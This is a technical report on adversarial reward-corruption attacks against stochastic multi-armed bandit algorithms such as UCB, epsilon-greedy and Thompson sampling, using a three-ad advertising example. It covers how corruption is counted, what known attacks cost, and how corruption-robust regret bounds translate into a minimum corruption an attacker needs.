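# What corruption-robust regret bounds imply about the cost of poisoning a bandit learner

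## The learner, the attacker, and how cost and damage are counted

In each round of a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one of K options, called arms, and observes only that arm's reward. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the learner does not know. The learner tries to collect as much reward as possible over T rounds, where T is called the horizon. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, list news recommendation, advertising, web search and the allocation of medical treatment among the uses of bandit algorithms. Because the learner acts on the rewards it observes, anyone who can falsify those rewards can influence its later choices.

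For example, an advertising platform might have three ads. A click counts as a reward of 1 and no click as 0. Viewers click on ad 1 with probability 0.6, ad 2 with probability 0.5 and ad 3 with probability 0.2 (real click rates are far lower, but these make the arithmetic easy). An arm's gap, Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus its own, so the gaps here are 0, 0.1 and 0.4.

True regret is the sum of the gaps of the arms pulled over all rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, a platform that always shows ad 3 has a true regret of 4,000 clicks, and one that picks ads at random has about 1,667. True regret is calculated from mean rewards, so a lucky run of clicks does not lower it. The literature usually calls it pseudo-regret. This report uses it throughout to measure damage.

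Some regret is unavoidable even when nobody interferes, since the platform can only discover that ad 2 is worse than ad 1 by showing both. Telling an arm with gap Δ from the best one takes on the order of log T/Δ² pulls, and each pull adds Δ to the regret, so each suboptimal arm contributes on the order of log T/Δ. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives a matching lower bound. If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than every power of T, that regret must eventually reach at least half the sum of log T/Δ over the suboptimal arms. For the three ads, the sum is about 115 at T = 10,000. Doubling the horizon adds fewer than 9 clicks to it, while random play loses another 1,667. This is why a clean regret (the regret an algorithm guarantees when nobody corrupts the rewards) of order log T counts as good.

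When the gaps are very small, the expression log T/Δ is no longer useful. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) notes that with gaps of about √(K/T), the unavoidable regret is of order √(KT). For three arms and 10,000 rounds, √(KT) is about 173.

### Three standard learners

UCB (upper confidence bound) tries every arm once, then always pulls the arm with the highest index. The index is the arm's average observed reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the bonus √(8 log t/N) for rewards between 0 and 1, where t is the current round and N is the number of times the arm has been pulled. Jun and colleagues use 3σ√(log t/N), where σ is a bound on the noise. With the first formula, an ad the platform has shown 500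 times by round 1,000 has a bonus of 0.33, and one shown 50 times has a bonus of 1.05. Rarely pulled arms therefore keep getting tried, though less and less often.

In round t, the ε-greedy algorithm explores with probability cK/t (capped at 1), pulling an arm chosen uniformly at random. Otherwise, it pulls the arm with the best average so far. The constant c sets how much it explores. Adding up the probabilities gives roughly cK log T exploration rounds, or c log T for each arm.

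Successive elimination, also known as active arm elimination, pulls all remaining arms in turn. It keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward, with a half-width of order √(log T/n) after n pulls, and discards an arm once its interval lies wholly below another's. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) derives the logarithmic regret from the fact that an arm with gap Δ survives for about log T/Δ² pulls. The algorithm never brings back a discarded arm, which is harmless when the rewards are genuine but a serious weakness if someone has tampered with the early ones.

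### When the attacker acts

An attacker replaces true rewards with false ones before the learner sees them. Models in the literature differ mainly in whether she must commit to the change before she knows which arm the learner has pulled.

The before-choice attacker comes from Lykouris and colleagues. Each round runs as follows.

1. The learner fixes a probability for each arm, using the history it has observed.
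2. Every arm generates a true reward for the round.
3. The attacker, who knows the history, the learner's probabilities and all the true rewards, sets a corrupted reward for every arm.
4. The learner draws an arm and observes that arm's corrupted reward.

Jun and colleagues study the after-choice attacker.

1. The learner pulls an arm.
2. That arm generates a true reward.
3. The attacker sees the arm and its reward, and decides how much to alter the reward.
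4. The learner observes the altered reward.

In both cases, the learner does not observe whether the reward it received was genuine. The attacker does not need to know the arms' true means, because she can estimate them from the rewards she intercepts.

The right protocol for an application depends on where the tampering happens. Jun and colleagues have in mind large distributed systems in which one module selects the arm, another collects the reward, and an intruder can strike where the two records are joined, so she has both the arm and the reward. Lykouris and colleagues motivate the before-choice model with click fraud. A bot triggers an ad by searching and then does not click, so the ad looks unpopular and a competitor gains. But a bot that looks at the ad before deciding whether to click knows which arm the learner pulled, so this example arguably fits the after-choice protocol better.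 Fake reviews that a competitor posts in advance fit the before-choice protocol better.

The order of moves matters only if the learner randomises. UCB and successive elimination compute their next arm from the history, so an attacker who knows the algorithm can compute the choice in advance. Lykouris and colleagues give this as the reason deterministic algorithms fail against an adaptive attacker. ε-greedy is unpredictable only in its exploration rounds.

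### How much corruption an attack uses

The before-choice attacker's budget is usually all-arm corruption, which is the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, summed over the rounds. The after-choice attacker's is usually pulled-arm corruption, which sums only the changes to the rewards of the arms the learner pulls. Suppose the platform chooses at random among its ads, and an attacker tries for five rounds to make ad 1 look bad.

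| Round | True rewards (ads 1, 2, 3) | Corrupted rewards (ads 1, 2, 3) | Ad shown | Largest change to any ad | Change to the ad shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 4 | 2 |

All-arm corruption is 4 and pulled-arm corruption is 2. In round 4 the attacker falsified two rewards. They count only once toward all-arm corruption, which takes the maximum across ads in each round. They add nothing to pulled-arm corruption, because the platform showed ad 3 and saw neither of them.

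Pulled-arm corruption never exceeds all-arm corruption and can be much smaller. Suppose the platform shows ad 1 with probability 1/100 in each of 10,000 rounds, and the attacker wants to erase every click on it. If she acts after the platform chooses, she only has to act in the roughly 100 rounds that show ad 1, and she erases about 60 clicks. If she acts before the choice, she has to erase the click in every round where ad 1 would have received one, which is about 6,000 clicks. The ratio between the two totals is one over the probability of showing the ad. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, identify the same effect in algorithms that divide an observed reward by the probability of the arm that produced it. If an attacker waits until a rare arm is pulled, that division magnifies her change to the reward when it enters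 the learner's estimate.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that the attacker's timing and the way corruption is counted are one distinction. An after-choice attacker can plan in advance what she will do to each arm's reward if the learner pulls it, then carry out the plan for the arm that is pulled. She is then a before-choice attacker whose corruption is counted only on that arm. Because all-arm corruption is at least as large as pulled-arm corruption, a regret bound stated in pulled-arm corruption also holds with all-arm corruption in its place, but the converse fails.

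Smaller differences in how papers measure corruption also affect how comparable two results are. Rangi and colleagues track the number of rounds attacked as well as the amount of corruption; when rewards are between 0 and 1, the amount cannot exceed the number of rounds attacked. Lykouris and colleagues require the budget to hold on every possible run, whereas Gupta and colleagues let the corruption vary from run to run and state their bound in terms of the amount that actually occurred. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), the attacker changes an arm's expected reward, while in most papers she changes the reward drawn in that round.

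### What the papers call the two attackers

The terminology is inconsistent. "Weak" usually means an attacker who acts before the learner chooses, but Wang and colleagues use it only for one who cannot react to the history at all, and call the before-choice attacker "medium". *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) calls the before-choice model "oblivious", although its attacker adapts to past rounds and to the learner's probabilities.

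| Work | Before-choice attacker | After-choice attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | corruption | |
| Gupta and colleagues | corruption | |
| Jun and colleagues | | attack |
| Rangi and colleagues | weak | strong |
| Ito | oblivious | targeted |
| Liu and colleagues | weak | strong |
| Wang and colleagues | medium, corruption | strong, attack |
| Di and Gu | weak | strong |

### Regret in true rewards and in corrupted rewards

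Researchers also disagree about which rewards should be used to calculate regret. Gupta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Di and Gu use the true rewards. Lykouris and colleagues use the corrupted rewards, comparing those the learner received with those the best single arm would have given.

The platform's regret over the five rounds above depends on which convention is used. In true clicks, always showing ad 1 would have earned 4 and the platform earned 3, so its regret is 1. In corrupted clicks, the best choice was ad 2, which would have earned 3, and the platform earned 1, so its regret is 2.

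Regret in true rewards and regret in corrupted rewards differ by at most 2C, where C is the all-arm corruption, as Ito and Wang and colleagues both observe. In one round, the learner's shortfall against any fixed arm is the difference between two rewards. An attacker who moves each reward by at most x changes that difference by at most 2x, and summing over the rounds gives 2C. Since this holds for every comparison arm, it holds for the best one. The factor 2 can be reached. Suppose two arms both have reward 1/2, and the attacker lowers the reward of the arm the learner pulls to 0 and raises the other to 1. Each round then adds 1/2 to C and 1 to regret in corrupted rewards, while regret in true rewards stays at zero.

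The comparison has to use either realised rewards on both sides, as in the table, or expectations on both sides. Going from mean rewards to realised ones also introduces sampling noise, but Gupta and colleagues show that a high-probability bound on pseudo-regret still holds after that step, weakened by a logarithmic factor.

If a bound already grows linearly in C, the conversion only raises the coefficient of C by 2. A bound that grows more slowly loses that advantage because the conversion makes it linear. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, analyse an algorithm whose regret in corrupted rewards is of order L + √(CL), where L is the sum of log T/Δ over the suboptimal arms. With L = 115, C = 1,000 and constants ignored, this is about 454. The corresponding bound on true regret is 2,000 higher, so treating 454 as a ceiling on the real damage would badly overrate the algorithm. Ito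 shows more generally that a square-root bound in corrupted rewards guarantees only a linear one in true rewards.

Exp3, an algorithm built for rewards that an adversary may choose freely, is an extreme case. Its regret in corrupted rewards is of order √T however much corruption there is, but an attacker can still poison it. If the attacker makes ad 3 look best throughout and the learner shows ad 3, its regret in corrupted rewards is small but its true regret is close to 4,000.

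In some settings, the corrupted rewards are the right ones to count. Ito's example is a forecaster who follows expert advice that someone has corrupted, and who incurs the resulting errors. If the attacker has falsified only what the learner observes, the true rewards should be counted instead. Gupta and colleagues put click fraud and fake reviews in this class, because an advertising platform's operator does not want to maximise fraudulent clicks.

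### Two things an attacker may want

Rangi and colleagues call an attack successful when it forces true regret to grow in proportion to T. Jun and colleagues set a more specific goal, in which the attacker picks a suboptimal target arm and succeeds if the learner pulls it in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

A takeover always causes linear regret, equal to the target's gap times T apart from lower-order terms. Over 10,000 rounds, the platform loses about 1,000 clicks if ad 2 takes over and about 4,000 if ad 3 does, though either advertiser would be equally pleased. A guarantee that limits regret therefore gives less protection against the promotion of a nearly optimal arm, because the attacker can fully succeed while causing little regret. Regret can also be linear without a takeover. For example, a platform that shows ad 3 in one round out of ten forever loses an average of 0.04 clicks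 per round.

Known attacks give upper bounds on the corruption needed for such results, and these are low for standard learners. For example, Jun and colleagues take over UCB with corruption that grows only like log T. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every possible attacker. A regret bound that grows with the corruption can provide one, because limiting the damage from a given amount of corruption also implies a minimum corruption for a given amount of damage. That minimum is the regret bound's certified cost. For the platform, the question is how much false reward an attacker must inject to make it lose 1,000 clicks in 10,000 rounds, and how that amount depends on the learner it runs and on what the attacker can see.

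## How a small amount of corruption takes over UCB and ε-greedy

UCB and ε-greedy rank arms by their average observed reward and seldom return to one that ranks low. An after-choice attacker can exploit this by lowering the average of every arm except her target. The learner then rarely pulls those arms, so it sees few of the uncorrupted rewards that would correct their averages, and the attacker needs little further corruption.

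An attacker who knew the true means could subtract a fixed amount from every reward that does not come from the target arm. The amount has to exceed the difference between the highest true mean and the target's. Jun and colleagues tried this on two arms with means 1 and 0, and subtracting 1.2 from each of the better arm's rewards made the learner choose the worse arm almost always. Subtracting 0.8 cannot work, because the better arm's mean still appears 0.2 higher. Jun and colleagues' main attacks do not require knowing the true means.

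### The attack on ε-greedy

Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward by the smallest amount that makes

observed average of the pulled arm ≤ average of the target − 2β(N),

where N is the number of times the learner has pulled the target. If the average is already low enough, she does nothing. The function β limits sampling error:

β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · log(π²KN²/(3δ)) ).

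With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of each arm's true rewards stays within β of its expected reward in every round. The target arm's average could be β too high when the attacker acts and β too low later, so it can fall by at most 2β. If the attacker lowers another arm's average to 2β below the target's, that arm therefore stays below the target until the learner pulls that arm again, when the attacker restores the margin.

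For example, take two arms with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. After 100 pulls, the target arm's average reward is 0, and 2β is 0.106. The better arm has a true mean of 1, but the attacker has lowered its average over four pulls to −0.16. The learner then explores, pulling the better arm a fifth time, and the true reward is 1.02. The attacker needs the average of all five rewards to be −0.106, which is 2β below the target's, so they must sum to −0.53. The first four sum to −0.64, so the learner must see a reward of 0.11, and the attacker subtracts 0.91.

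That is close to the arm's lead of 1, and Jun and colleagues prove that this holds generally: the average change per pull is at most the lead plus an allowance for noise. The total then depends on how often the learner pulls the other arms. The attacker ensures that it never does so when exploiting, but she cannot stop it exploring, which it does about c log T times per arm. The total corruption is therefore of order

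(sum of the leads) · log T + σK√(log T),

ignoring factors of log log T. Over long horizons the first term dominates, so noisier rewards make little difference to the attacker.

Jun and colleagues simulated the attack with two normally distributed arms, a gap of 0.1, σ = 0.1 and an exploration probability of 1/t. In 10,000 rounds, the learner pulled the worse arm 9,994 times with the attack and 6 times without it. This exploration rate gives each arm about five exploratory pulls in 10,000 rounds, so the attack left the better arm with little more than its exploratory pulls, as the worse arm had without the attack. True regret rose from 0.6 to 999. The attacker only had to alter the six rewards from the better arm, and the paper's bound on the total change to the rewards is less than 5 for six pulls.

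### Why the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone

The attacker could instead raise the target's rewards until it looked like the best arm, but this takes much more corruption than lowering the other arms' rewards. A successful attack makes the learner pull the target in nearly every round and stop pulling the other arms, so she would have to keep corrupting the target's rewards. Raising the average of n rewards by Δ takes nΔ of corruption in total, and if she stops, uncorrupted rewards gradually bring the average back down. For ad 2 in the advertising example, which has a gap of 0.1, this comes to about 1,000 false clicks over 10,000 rounds. The platform also loses about 1,000 clicks, so each false click loses it only about one real click.

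This reasoning assumes that the attacker can respond to each pull. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies an attacker who plants fake records before the learner starts, as a seller might plant reviews, and measures the attack by the number of records planted. The attacks on UCB that need the fewest records use a substantial share of them to give the target arm high rewards. They also require far more corruption than attacks that respond to each pull. Where the paper's upper and lower bounds agree, the attacker needs on the order of T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3) fake records, or about 30,000 for two arms and a million rounds if constants are ignored.

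### The attack on UCB

UCB needs a larger margin than ε-greedy. Its bonus for an arm grows while the arm goes unpulled, so an arm that sits only just below the target will soon have the highest index again. Jun and colleagues add a further margin Δ₀, which the attacker chooses. She leaves the initial pull of each arm alone. After that, whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, she lowers the reward until

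observed average of the pulled arm ≤ average of the target − 2β(N) − Δ₀.

The learner cannot pull the arm again until the arm's bonus, 3σ√(log t/n) after n pulls, exceeds Δ₀. This requires n < 9σ² log t/Δ₀², which limits the total number of times the learner pulls that arm.

Their Theorem 2 makes this precise. Let M = 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log T, and suppose T is at least 2K and δ at most 1/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner pulls each non-target arm at most M times, and the total corruption is at most

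M · Σ(lead + Δ₀) + σ(K − 1) · √( 32M · log(π²KM²/(3δ)) ),

where the sum runs over the non-target arms. The first term charges the attacker an arm's lead plus the margin for every pull of that arm. The second covers the noise in those arms' rewards, since she has to cancel any lucky draws.

The table evaluates the bound for two arms and a million rounds, with a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Margin Δ₀ | Most pulls of the better arm | First term | Second term | Bound on total corruption |
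|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 126 | 139.0 | 24.3 | 163.2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 14.9 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 12.3 | 2.0 | 14.3 |

True regret is close to 1,000,000 in every row. With a small margin, the exploration bonus repeatedly leads UCB to pull the better arm again, and the attacker has to cancel that arm's lead of 1 each time. Beyond a certain point, a larger margin prevents no more of these pulls and only makes each change larger.

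If Δ₀ is about σ, the attack cost grows like log T. An attacker who knows the horizon T can instead set Δ₀ to about σ√(log T), which reduces the part of the cost that grows with T to order Kσ√(log T). The arms' leads then add an amount that does not depend on T. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who does not know T can do as well.

They also simulated the attack on UCB for 10,000,000 rounds. The learner pulled the worse arm in all but 2 rounds, whereas without the attack it pulled that arm only 156 times. The attacker does not alter rewards from the initial pulls, so one of the two rewards from the better arm was genuine, and falsifying the other was enough to control the rest of the run. The cost curves have the same shape, with a large change near the start and slow growth afterwards.

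### How small the cost can be when rewards are unbounded

If one false reward can be enough, the attack with the least total corruption is presumably a single large change to one reward. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes such an attack for a known horizon. An arm that has been pulled once has a bonus of at most 3σ√(log T) within T rounds. The attacker therefore lowers the first reward from each non-target arm until the arm's average is below the target's by slightly more than this maximum. With high probability, the learner never tries those arms again. With a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the maximum bonus is 1.12, so the attacker must lower the arm's first reward by about 2.1 plus a small allowance for noise.

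More pulls only make it more expensive. If the learner pulls an arm n times in total, keeping it down costs roughly

n · lead + 3σ√(n log T).

In the same example, this is 2.1 for one pull, 13.5 for ten and 111 for a hundred. Jun and colleagues' attack with a small margin needs a lot of corruption because it allows more than a hundred pulls.

Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020, revised 2024), an expanded version of the paper, answers the question about unknown horizons. The attacker replaces the fixed margin Δ₀ with one that grows exponentially, equal to 3σeⁿ after n pulls of an arm. This margin exceeds any bonus the learner can give the arm as long as log t is below e²ⁿ. One pull is enough for about 1,600 rounds and two are enough for more than 10²³, so in practice the learner never pulls a non-target arm a third time.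 In general, it pulls each non-target arm at most about ½ log log T times. The total corruption is of order Kσ√(log T) plus the sum of the leads, again ignoring log log T factors.

The same idea works against Thompson sampling, another standard learner. In each round, it draws a random value for each arm from a normal distribution, centred on the arm's observed average and with variance 1/n after n pulls, then pulls the arm with the highest value. Over T draws, the highest value for an arm with a single pull will be about √(2 log T) above its average, which is 5.3 for a million rounds. The attacker has to push the average down by a comparable amount, so the corruption needed is also of order √(log T).

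Zuo ran these attacks on two normally distributed arms for a million rounds, with Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB for comparison. These are some of the average costs.

| σ | Gap | Jun and colleagues, UCB | Zuo, UCB | Zuo, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

Noise matters more for UCB because its bonus is proportional to σ, whereas this version of Thompson sampling draws with the same variance regardless of σ. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attack, which would need less corruption with a larger margin. Its corruption totals are close to the first term of Theorem 2's bound with the margin Δ₀ equal to σ. For the second row, a margin of 1.5 lowers the full bound to 8.7, though Zuo's attack needed only 2.4.

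Zuo proves that no attack on UCB can succeed with total corruption of lower order than √(log T), for two arms with normal rewards and a sufficiently large T. If the total corruption is less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, then with probability 0.9 the learner pulls the best arm in more than one round in 26. The proof looks at the last round in which the learner pulls the target. If the attack has succeeded, the target has at least 25 times as many pulls as the best arm and hence a much smaller bonus. For the target to have the higher index, the attacker must have lowered the best arm's average by its lead over the target plus most of its bonus. Even if the learner has pulled the best arm only once, this takes corruption of order Δ + σ√(log T).

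A similar bound holds for Thompson sampling. If the attacker's total corruption is at most Δ + 0.1√(log T), the learner still plays the best arm in more than a tenth of the rounds, with probability 0.81. The results for both learners establish how the required corruption grows with T, but not how large it is. With σ and the gap both equal to 1, the UCB bound at a million rounds is 0.82, about a twentieth of the corruption Zuo's attack used in the simulation.

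ε-greedy is harder to take over in this sense. It explores the best arm about c log T times however bad that arm looks, and every exploratory pull brings in another honest reward. A single large lie wears off as these accumulate. To keep the average down, the attacker has to cancel the arm's lead for each pull, so the cost is of order Δ log T. Zuo shows that spending cΔ log T/6 or less leaves the best arm with more than a quarter of the rounds, with probability 0.8. Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy therefore already has the right order of growth. Squaring the horizon doubles the cost of poisoning ε-greedy and adds about 41% to the part of UCB's cost that grows.

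A single very large false reward may also be easy to detect. In the example where the attacker lowers a reward by 2.1, the learner sees about −1.1 from an arm whose rewards normally fall within a few tenths of 1, so the false reward is 21 standard deviations from the arm's mean. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang et al., 2024) examines attacks that must also escape a detection method. It finds that the success of these attacks against ε-greedy and a standard version of UCB depends on the environment and on the reward from the first pull.

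### What changes when rewards lie between 0 and 1

An attacker on the advertising platform can erase an ad's clicks but cannot report negative ones, so she can lower the ad's average only to zero. UCB's bonus for the ad keeps growing while the ad is not shown, and the learner eventually shows it again.

Suppose the attacker wants ad 2, with a click rate of 0.5, to replace ad 1, with 0.6. Even if ad 1's recorded average is zero, the learner keeps showing it until its bonus, here √(8 log t/n), drops below about 0.5. That takes 32 log T showings, or 442 in a million rounds. Viewers click in about 265 of those, and the attacker has to erase every click. She gains nothing by erasing fewer, since the ad would then look better and the learner would show it more often. Promoting ad 3, with a click rate of 0.2, requires many more erased clicks. The bonus has to fall below 0.2 for both of the other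 ads, which takes about 2,760 showings of each and 3,040 erased clicks in total.

These attacks use an amount of corruption proportional to log T rather than √(log T). Rangi and colleagues prove that any successful attack on UCB needs corruption that grows at least this fast. Their key lemma is that UCB pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times in the first t rounds, for large enough t and any observed rewards in [0,1]. The lemma applies from about 13,000 rounds for two arms and 36,000 for three. At a million rounds, it guarantees at least 14 pulls of each arm.

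The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that by round t, UCB has pulled k of the arms fewer than log(t/2) times each.

1. Divide the rounds between t/2 and 3t/4 into k log(t/2) blocks of equal length. The neglected arms have fewer pulls in total than there are blocks, so in at least one block the learner pulls none of them.
2. Throughout that block, each neglected arm has a bonus above √8, or about 2.83. Its average cannot be negative, so its index is also above 2.83.
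3. Every other arm has an average of at most 1. Once the learner has pulled it slightly more than 8 log t times, its bonus is below 1 and its index below 2, so UCB cannot choose it again while a neglected arm has an index of 2.83.
4. The learner therefore runs out of arms to pull after roughly 8K log t rounds. But the block is t/(4k log(t/2)) rounds long, which is more than that when t is large.

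The argument uses both limits on the rewards. Because rewards cannot fall below 0, the attacker cannot cancel a neglected arm's bonus with one enormous negative reward, as Zuo's attack does. The upper limit of 1 prevents her from raising another arm's rewards enough for it to outrank the neglected one.

These forced pulls also dilute the corruption. If the attacker has changed an arm's rewards by a total of C and the learner has pulled the arm n times, the arm's average is off by at most C/n. When C is smaller than log(t/2), it is also smaller than n, so C/n < √(C/n) < √(log t/n), which is about a third of UCB's bonus. The rest of the bonus still covers ordinary sampling noise, so UCB behaves much as it would without an attack.

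From this, Rangi and colleagues derive that if the total corruption is at most (log T)^(1−ε) for some ε between 0 and 1, UCB's regret is at most a constant times

T^(1−αε) · (largest gap) + Σ log T/Δ.

Here α can be chosen freely as long as αε is at most 1/2, though larger values of α require a longer horizon. The regret grows more slowly than T, so an attacker with this budget cannot cause linear regret and therefore cannot take over the learner. Replacing every non-target reward with zero requires total corruption of order log T. This attack also works on any other learner with logarithmic regret, so the lower bound for UCB has the right order.

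The guarantee is weak at realistic horizons, though. With T = 1,000,000, ε = 0.1 and α = 1.8, it covers an attacker with a budget of up to about 10.6. The first term of the regret bound, with the constant from the proof, is then about 166,000 times the largest gap, or a sixth of the worst possible regret. Rangi and colleagues extend the result to attackers whose budget holds only on average and who may occasionally exceed it by a wide margin. Regret remains sublinear, but the bound includes a term T/(log T)^(ε/2), which is 88% of T for these values.

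For ε-greedy, the limits on rewards do not change how fast the required corruption grows with T, because exploration already forces about log T pulls. But ε-greedy can take far less corruption to poison than UCB. With c = 1, it explores ad 1 about 14 times in a million rounds, and the attacker can promote ad 2 by erasing around 8 clicks, compared with 265 for UCB. A larger c raises the number of clicks the attacker must erase under ε-greedy proportionally. With either algorithm, the platform loses about 100,000 clicks.

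## Turning a regret bound into a lower bound on the attacker's cost

Suppose a learner's true regret over T rounds is at most

A(T) + αC

against every attacker of a given type, where C is the attacker's total corruption. A(T) is the clean regret, and α is the most damage that each unit of corruption can add. If an attack causes damage D, then D ≤ A(T) + αC, so

C ≥ (D − A(T))/α.

This lower bound is a rearrangement of the regret bound, so it holds for every attack the regret bound covers. If an attacker makes the learner choose an arm with gap Δ in almost every round, the regret is about ΔT, so the total corruption must be at least about (ΔT − A(T))/α.

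In the advertising platform example, if A(T) is 300 clicks over 10,000 rounds and α is 2, the attacker needs corruption of at least 350 to make the platform lose 1,000 clicks. To make ad 3 take over, she needs at least 1,850, because the platform would then lose 4,000 clicks. These values of A(T) and α are round numbers for illustration, and the constants in published proofs are much larger.

The difference from UCB is clearer over a million rounds. Erasing about 265 clicks was enough to promote ad 2 under UCB, but with α still equal to 2 and A(T) as high as 1,000, promoting it against the robust learner would require corruption of at least 49,500.

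Gupta and colleagues prove a bound of this form for the before-choice attacker, with α of order K. *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Liu, Li and Li, 2021) reduces α to a constant that does not depend on the number of arms.

### Bounds with other shapes

The same rearrangement works for any bound that increases with C.

| True regret is at most | Certified cost of damage D | Certified cost of a takeover |
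|---|---|---|
| A(T) + αC | (D − A(T))/α | (ΔT − A(T))/α |
| A(T) · C | D/A(T) | ΔT/A(T) |
| A(T) + αC² | √((D − A(T))/α) | √((ΔT − A(T))/α) |

If A(T) is logarithmic, a multiplicative bound still certifies a cost that is linear in T up to logarithmic factors, but it can be far smaller than the additive one. The earlier bound by Lykouris and colleagues has this weakness. Leaving out constants, each unit of corruption can add

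K · log²(KT/δ) · Σ 1/Δ

to the regret, where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With two arms, the certified cost of a takeover is therefore of order Δ²T/log²(T/δ), so halving the target's gap divides it by four.

For the three ads, the coefficient is K · Σ 1/Δ = 37.5 in the older bound and K = 3 in Gupta and colleagues' bound. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the older bound implies that a takeover by ad 3 over 10,000 rounds requires at least about 107 false clicks, and the newer one implies at least 1,333. With δ = 0.05, the squared logarithm is 177, and including it reduces the 107 to less than one false click.

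Lykouris and colleagues also give a version of the bound that counts corruption separately for each arm. An arm's contribution to the regret then depends only on its own gap, the corruption of its rewards and the corruption of the best arm's rewards. An attacker promoting ad 3 therefore has to falsify the rewards of ad 3 or ad 1 heavily, and cannot succeed by corrupting only ad 2.

A regret bound that is quadratic in the corruption gives a much weaker lower bound on how much corruption an attacker needs. Wang and colleagues prove a quadratic bound for an attacker who acts after seeing the learner's choice and whose budget the learner does not know. They point out that corruption of order √T can then be enough to cause linear regret.

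Inverting a bound correctly requires knowing which regret it limits. The Tsallis-INF bound, L + √(CL), limits regret measured in corrupted rewards. With L = 115, inverting it as if it limited true regret would give (4,000 − 115)²/115, or about 131,000, as the corruption needed for ad 3 to take over. That is impossible, because an attacker who changes each reward by at most 1 can use at most 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. Adding 2C, as Ito does, converts the bound to true regret and lowers the certified minimum corruption to about 1,720, again ignoring constants.

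### Average damage and the chance of a takeover

Some regret bounds hold on average and others hold with high probability. A bound on average has the form

E[regret] ≤ A(T) + α · E[C],

so the attacker's average corruption must be at least (E[regret] − A(T))/α. This says little about any single run. True regret is never negative, so Markov's inequality limits how often a takeover can happen. If the attacker's corruption never exceeds C, she can cause damage D with probability at most (A(T) + αC)/D.

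A high-probability bound says that regret is at most A(T) + αC with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability that an attacker causes damage D with total corruption below (D − A(T))/α is therefore at most δ. The table compares the two bounds for a takeover by ad 3, using A(T) = 300 and α = 2 for both, and δ = 0.05.

| Attacker's maximum corruption | Highest chance of takeover, bound on average | Highest chance of takeover, high-probability bound |
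|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 5% |
| 500 | 32.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 57.5% | 5% |
| 1,850 | 100% | 100% |

A bound on the average thus leaves room for an attacker who occasionally succeeds at low cost, though it does not show that such an attack exists. For instance, tossing a coin to decide whether to attack does not help her, because it reduces her average cost and the average damage in the same proportion. But rare, very large losses do occur even without an attacker. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that algorithms optimised for expected regret necessarily have a very heavy-tailed regret distribution, specifically a truncated Cauchy. In a Cauchy tail, doubling a value only halves the chance of exceeding it. They also show that the regret of optimised UCB algorithms can grow much faster than the usual theory suggests if the problem differs even slightly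 from the one assumed, as it arguably does when rewards are corrupted.

The high-probability version is stronger, and the regret bound grows only slowly as δ shrinks. In Gupta and colleagues' bound, δ appears only inside a logarithm, in the factor log((K/δ) log T) that multiplies the clean regret. For three arms and 10,000 rounds, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 roughly doubles this factor. The learner has to choose δ in advance, though, because the algorithm uses it to set how long it explores.

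Gupta and colleagues derive their bound on expected regret from the high-probability bound by setting its failure probability δ to 1/T. Regret can never exceed T, so the runs in which the bound fails add at most 1 to the expectation. Deriving a high-probability bound from a bound on expected regret would require Markov's inequality, which gives the much weaker limits in the table's middle column.

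### Why no learner can force more than a linear cost

No algorithm can make the certified cost of a takeover grow faster than linearly in T, because in every round a before-choice attacker can lower the rewards of every arm better than her target, whether or not the learner pulls them.

To promote ad 3, for example, she lowers the apparent click rates of ads 1 and 2 from 0.6 and 0.5 to just under 0.2 by erasing clicks. She has to erase a click on ad 1 in about 40% of rounds, and she can erase the clicks on ad 2 in those same rounds without adding to all-arm corruption. Over 10,000 rounds, the corruption totals about 4,000, which is ad 3's gap times T. Corruption of roughly the largest gap times T is therefore enough to promote any arm.

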